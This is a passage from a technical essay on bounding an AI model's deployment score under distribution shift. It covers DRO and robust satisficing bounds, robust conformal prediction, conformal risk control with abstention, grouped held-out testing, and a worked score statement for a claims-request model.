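| Share of hard requests | Accuracy on hard requests that gives a score of 0.60 | Fall from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | none |

A manager who hears only the 75% figure would not learn that a 60% share and a ten-point fall in accuracy have the same effect. The method also gives no probability for any of these changes, and it doesn't help someone who publishes a score for readers with different thresholds. It works best alongside the other two methods, which show whether the break-even shift is close to shifts that have already occurred.

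### What remains of a guarantee outside the set

Li and colleagues' theory covers predictors fitted by DRO over a Wasserstein ball of radius r, such as a regression that predicts scores. Let d be the distance from the benchmark distribution to the deployment distribution, and let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between inputs. They bound the predictor's regret in deployment, whether or not the deployment distribution is in the ball. The bound is

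$$L\,(d-r)_+ \;+\; \Lambda_r \;+\; (J_P - J_Q) \;+\; \text{a sampling term of order } n^{-1/2}.$$

The first term counts only the part of the shift outside the ball. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the largest possible increase in the best benchmark predictor's loss within the ball, so it grows with $r$. $J_P$ and $J_Q$ are the smallest achievable losses on the benchmark and in deployment, and they don't depend on $r$.

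Suppose L = 1, d = 0.3, and the loss of the best benchmark predictor rises at half the maximum rate, so that $\Lambda_r = 0.5r$.

| Radius | Uncovered shift | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A radius that is somewhat too small still helps, but one that is twice as large as it should be gives no better bound than a radius of zero. If the penalty rises at the full rate, the sum is L times the larger of d and r, so no radius improves on a radius of zero. This happens in the paper's small example, where DRO with any radius below 1 also picks the same decision as ordinary fitting. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a method with a smaller limit doesn't necessarily perform better.

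A similar argument applies to a worst-case score. If m(x) changes by at most C per unit of distance, the true score is at least the worst-case score minus $C(d-r)_+$. In the running example, where the two types are one unit apart and C is 0.40, a radius of 0.2 gives a worst-case score of 0.74. Deployment is at distance 0.3, so the lower bound is 0.74 − 0.04 = 0.70, which equals the true score. An evaluator who doesn't know d can still report that the guarantee falls by 0.04 for every 0.1 of distance beyond the radius.

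Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, which does not use a ball. The analyst accepts a training loss slightly above the minimum, by ε, and the method finds the predictor whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distance grows. If the rate is k, the bound contains $kd + \varepsilon$ in place of the first two terms. They find that DRO has the better bound when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the analyst knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. If k is half of L, for instance, robust satisficing has the smaller shift term when the assumed distance is at most half the true one.

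### Conformal prediction and robust validation

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into sets of outcomes that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction, such as the distance between the predicted and actual values. The analyst computes this score on n graded calibration examples and sets the threshold at the kth smallest score, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up. With 999 examples, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every outcome whose nonconformity score is at most the threshold.

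If the new example is exchangeable with the others, its nonconformity is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the set contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds for any model, though a poor one gives large sets. The 95% is an average over all inputs, and coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input.

The guarantee can fail when the mix of inputs changes. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reweighted the test inputs of nine regression datasets along their main direction of variation. Even small shifts often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

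Their remedy is to raise the threshold until the sets cover every distribution in a ball around the calibration distribution. For a chi-square ball, the calculation is the same as for a worst-case score. Whether a set contains the outcome is a yes-or-no result, so if coverage is β without a shift, its variance is β(1 − β) and the lowest coverage in a ball of radius ρ is

$$\beta - \sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

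The analyst solves for the β that makes this equal 0.95 and uses the corresponding threshold. This β depends only on the radius and the target.

| Chi-square radius | Coverage needed without a shift | Fewest calibration examples that give a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.968 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0.986 | 74 |
| 0.5625 | 0.996 | 262 |

The last row uses the shift radius from the running example. The threshold in that row depends on the worst 0.4% of the calibration examples, so it is high and imprecise.

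Coverage declines gradually as the true divergence grows beyond the chosen radius. Ignoring sampling error, sets built for a radius of 0.01 cover at least 83.5% of outcomes if the true divergence is 0.5625, compared with 78.7% for ordinary conformal sets.

To estimate the radius, Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data may well shift as much as parts of the existing data differ from one another. They draw random directions in feature space. Along each one, they search for the band of inputs with the worst coverage, considering only bands that hold at least a set share of the validation data (a third in one experiment). They then raise the threshold until the worst band reaches the target coverage in most directions, and convert that threshold into a radius. A faster version uses regression to find the single direction in which nonconformity rises most.

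Cauchois and colleagues tested this on image sets other researchers had collected by carefully repeating the procedures behind the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more in every case without being much larger. This is good evidence for modest, natural shifts. But the method, which they call heuristic, can only find variation that the validation data contain. If the data include no requests with photographs, we can't learn from any band how the model handles them.

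In another test they fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the shifts they had simulated. A real evaluator would not know the median divergence of future shifts. With this radius, average coverage was above 95% on five of the nine datasets, even though the divergences they report for those five, from 0.02 to 3.65, all exceed it. The simulated shifts were evidently far from the worst ones for coverage.

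Conformal sets cover single outcomes, so they are nearly useless for individual right-or-wrong grades. When a model succeeds 82% of the time, a 95% set must often contain both "right" and "wrong". To bound an average score, the evaluator can treat each customer as one example and define nonconformity as the customer's predicted score minus the actual score. With 19 past customers, the evaluator can subtract the largest of these differences from the next customer's predicted score to get a 95% lower limit, provided the customers are exchangeable.

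### When protection becomes useless

A guarantee can hold and still be uninformative. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur or fog to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 1,000 clean pictures with a coverage target of 90%. Under noise, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe.

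The robust methods allow every nonconformity score to move by a small distance and a small share of the scores to move anywhere. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur.

| Method | Distance allowed | Share allowed | Coverage | Median set size | Trials in which sets held all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 0 | 0 | 0.874 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, distance only | 0.008 | 0 | 0.948 | 4.4 | 3% |
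| Conformal, both, on average | 0.002 | 2% | 0.907 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal, both, stricter | 0.002 | 2% | 0.960 | 6.8 | 0% |
| DRO, both, stricter | 0.002 | 2% | 0.967 | 10.7 | 34% |

The stricter guarantee requires 90% coverage for at least 90% of the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn, not only on average over them. The DRO version handles sampling error by adding a further distance of 0.02 to the threshold.

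The sets grew steeply with the allowed distance and only gently with the allowed share. Nonconformity here is one minus the probability that the model assigns to a class, so it can't exceed 1. Most of the 1,000 classes have a probability close to zero, so their nonconformity is just below 1. Slightly raising a threshold that is already high therefore admits many of them, and a threshold above 1 admits them all. The same thing happened without any shift on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, where adding 0.003 to the threshold produced sets with all four options in 16% of trials.

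When the measure of error has no upper limit, prediction sets grow more smoothly as the allowed shift increases. Long and colleagues calibrated predictions of vehicle positions on straight driving and tested them on turns. Ordinary sets had a radius of 20 metres and covered 67% of the turning vehicles, while robust sets needed 30 to 37 metres to cover more than 90%. An average score is more like the picture example, because it must lie between 0 and 1 and a wide enough interval covers the whole range.

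Long and colleagues chose the distance and share in the table so that the third method just reached 90% at the mildest severity. Doing so required graded examples of the shifted pictures, which an evaluator often lacks. They list estimating the distance and share from data as an open problem.

A system can also protect itself by declining to answer. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed outcomes to other losses. It sets a threshold, for example the confidence a language model needs before it answers, to keep the expected loss below a target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out a limit that binds every such method. Suppose the model's error rate over all inputs is μ, the target for answered inputs is t, and the model answers a share p of them. Even if it would have got every declined input wrong, μ is at most $tp + (1-p)$,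 so the share it declines must be at least

$$\frac{\mu - t}{1 - t} .$$

In the running example, a company that wants at most 10% of the system's answers to be wrong would have to pass at least 9% of requests to people under the benchmark's mix of requests, and at least 22% in deployment. If accuracy on hard requests fell to 0.30, the deployment minimum would be 33%. These figures assume that the system ranks requests perfectly by risk, so real systems will have to pass on more.

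Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another in 16 runs, for instance from the trivia questions of TriviaQA to those of NQ Open. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the inputs the models answered, and they exceeded it in 14 runs. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results arrive did no better at any of seven settings. In the runs that met the target, the models declined nearly everything. This failure was partly unavoidable, because the error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so any valid method would have had to decline at least 33% to 82% of the inputs. The models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, were also much weaker than current ones. But any model whose error rate in deployment is above the target has to decline some inputs to meet it.

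A monitor that received the correct result for every input, including the declined ones, never missed the target in the same 16 runs. Where the target was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of the inputs. Kotte also proves that a method that learns only about answered inputs can't guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts unless it never answers. An evaluator should therefore grade some of the requests that a model declined.

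Choosing the threshold can itself weaken the guarantee. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider losses that don't fall steadily as the threshold changes. With 100 candidate thresholds, their bound allows the expected loss to exceed its target by up to 0.056 with 1,000 graded examples and up to 0.018 with 10,000. An evaluator who tries many radii and keeps the first that seems to pass runs a similar risk.

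### Testing on whole sites, users and periods

A random split of past data is a poor test of a guarantee against shift, since it makes the two halves alike. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how misleading it can be for models that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate someone in an underground mine. They trained 112 matched configurations under three kinds of split and measured precision, the share of a model's reports of a given place that are correct, averaged over places.

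| Data held out | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random parts of the recordings | 0.992 |
| A whole device | 0.797 |
| A whole person, on a held-out device | 0.532 |

Across configurations, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new device and 0.41 for a new person. Leakage causes part of this gap. The models' inputs are overlapping stretches of the recordings, and neighbouring stretches can share more than 99% of their data, so a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. An evaluator fitting a score regression can have the same problem if the data include several benchmark questions about one document or repeated requests from one customer.

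The random split was no use for choosing a configuration either. Its ranking of the 96 configurations that had learned anything was essentially unrelated to the rankings under the other two splits, which largely agreed with each other.

Platte and colleagues returned to one mine 34 months later with a newer phone and the person whose data they had held out. For the best type of input, median precision was 0.42 on the locations they could still reach, down from 0.66 in the earlier test on a new person. Some of the fall may come from markers they had to reconstruct. Counting all 95 original locations, including the 53 they could no longer reach, would have given 0.19, so the choice of which locations to count mattered about as much as the 34-month gap.

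For a score estimate, a check along these lines has five steps:

1. Group the past graded data by site, customer and period, and keep all of one user's data in the same group.
2. Leave out one group, and use only the others and the benchmark to choose the radius and calculate the bound.
3. Compare the bound with the score that the model actually achieved on the group left out.
4. Repeat this for every group, and record how often the bound held and how far it was from the realized score.
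5. Grade a random sample of current deployment requests, including any that the model declined.

The distance in the fourth step matters because a lower bound of zero always holds. The realized scores of small groups are noisy, so some valid bounds will appear to fail.

When a group's score falls below the bound, the evaluator can learn why by checking whether the group's mix of inputs was in the allowed set. If the mix was outside the set, the radius was too small. If it was inside and the score fell below the bound by more than noise can explain, accuracy changed within the recorded types. Enlarging the set would not address that change, so the evaluator needs fresh grades or better features.

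It takes many groups to confirm a high coverage rate. If the bound holds for all 20 of 20 independent groups, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it holds for at least 86% of such groups. Showing with the same confidence that it holds for at least 95% takes 59 groups without a failure. Platte and colleagues arrive at the same number for repeated training runs, because they approve a model on its 5% quantile rather than its mean. A mean can hide failed runs. In one of their configurations, mean precision was 0.325, far above the chance level of about 0.01, although 34 of the 77 runs had collapsed to almost zero. Few companies will have 59 comparable customers or sites, so most will have to report a weaker claim.

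The last step is necessary because all the held-out groups come from the past. Suppose the company grades 100 routine and 100 hard requests, drawn at random within each type from September to November 2026, and finds 89 and 47 correct answers. Weighted for an even mix, the score is 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.74. This is consistent with the reweighted benchmark score of 0.70 and doesn't rely on the benchmark. The result would not rule out a fall of several points on hard requests.

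### A score statement for the running example

The evaluator can set the allowed hard share at 40% to 60%, slightly wider than the range in the 19 months of logs. As the hard share rises from 40% to 60%, the expected score falls from 0.74 to 0.66. The standard errors at those two ends are 0.016 and 0.022, so the 95% interval extends from 0.66 − 0.04 = 0.62 to 0.74 + 0.03 = 0.77.

| Part of the statement | Content |
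|---|---|
| Population | All requests that customers submit in English through the claims form from January to March 2027, answered by the current model with document search on. Each request counts once. |
| Estimate | 0.70, for an even mix of routine and hard requests |
| Allowed shifts | The share of hard requests may change. Accuracy on each type stays at its benchmark level. |
| Size of the set | 40% to 60% hard requests, compared with 20% on the benchmark and 41% to 58% in the monthly logs since May 2025 |
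| Interval | 0.62 to 0.77. The 95% level covers sampling error for any mix in the set, but not the chance that the mix leaves the set. |
| Check | 200 graded requests from September to November 2026 gave 0.68, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.74. |
| Changes that would bring the score down to 0.60 | 75% hard requests, or 60% hard requests with accuracy on them down to 0.40 |
| Untested assumptions | Accuracy within each type will not change after November. Customers will not start sending new kinds of request or adapt their requests to the model. The hard share has no trend that would take it past 60%. |

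A company that needs a score of 0.60 can go ahead if it accepts these assumptions. One that needs 0.65 can't yet tell whether the score is high enough, because the interval includes lower values. Most of the sampling error comes from the 200 hard benchmark items, and adding enough of them would shrink the interval towards 0.66 to 0.74, which is just above 0.65.
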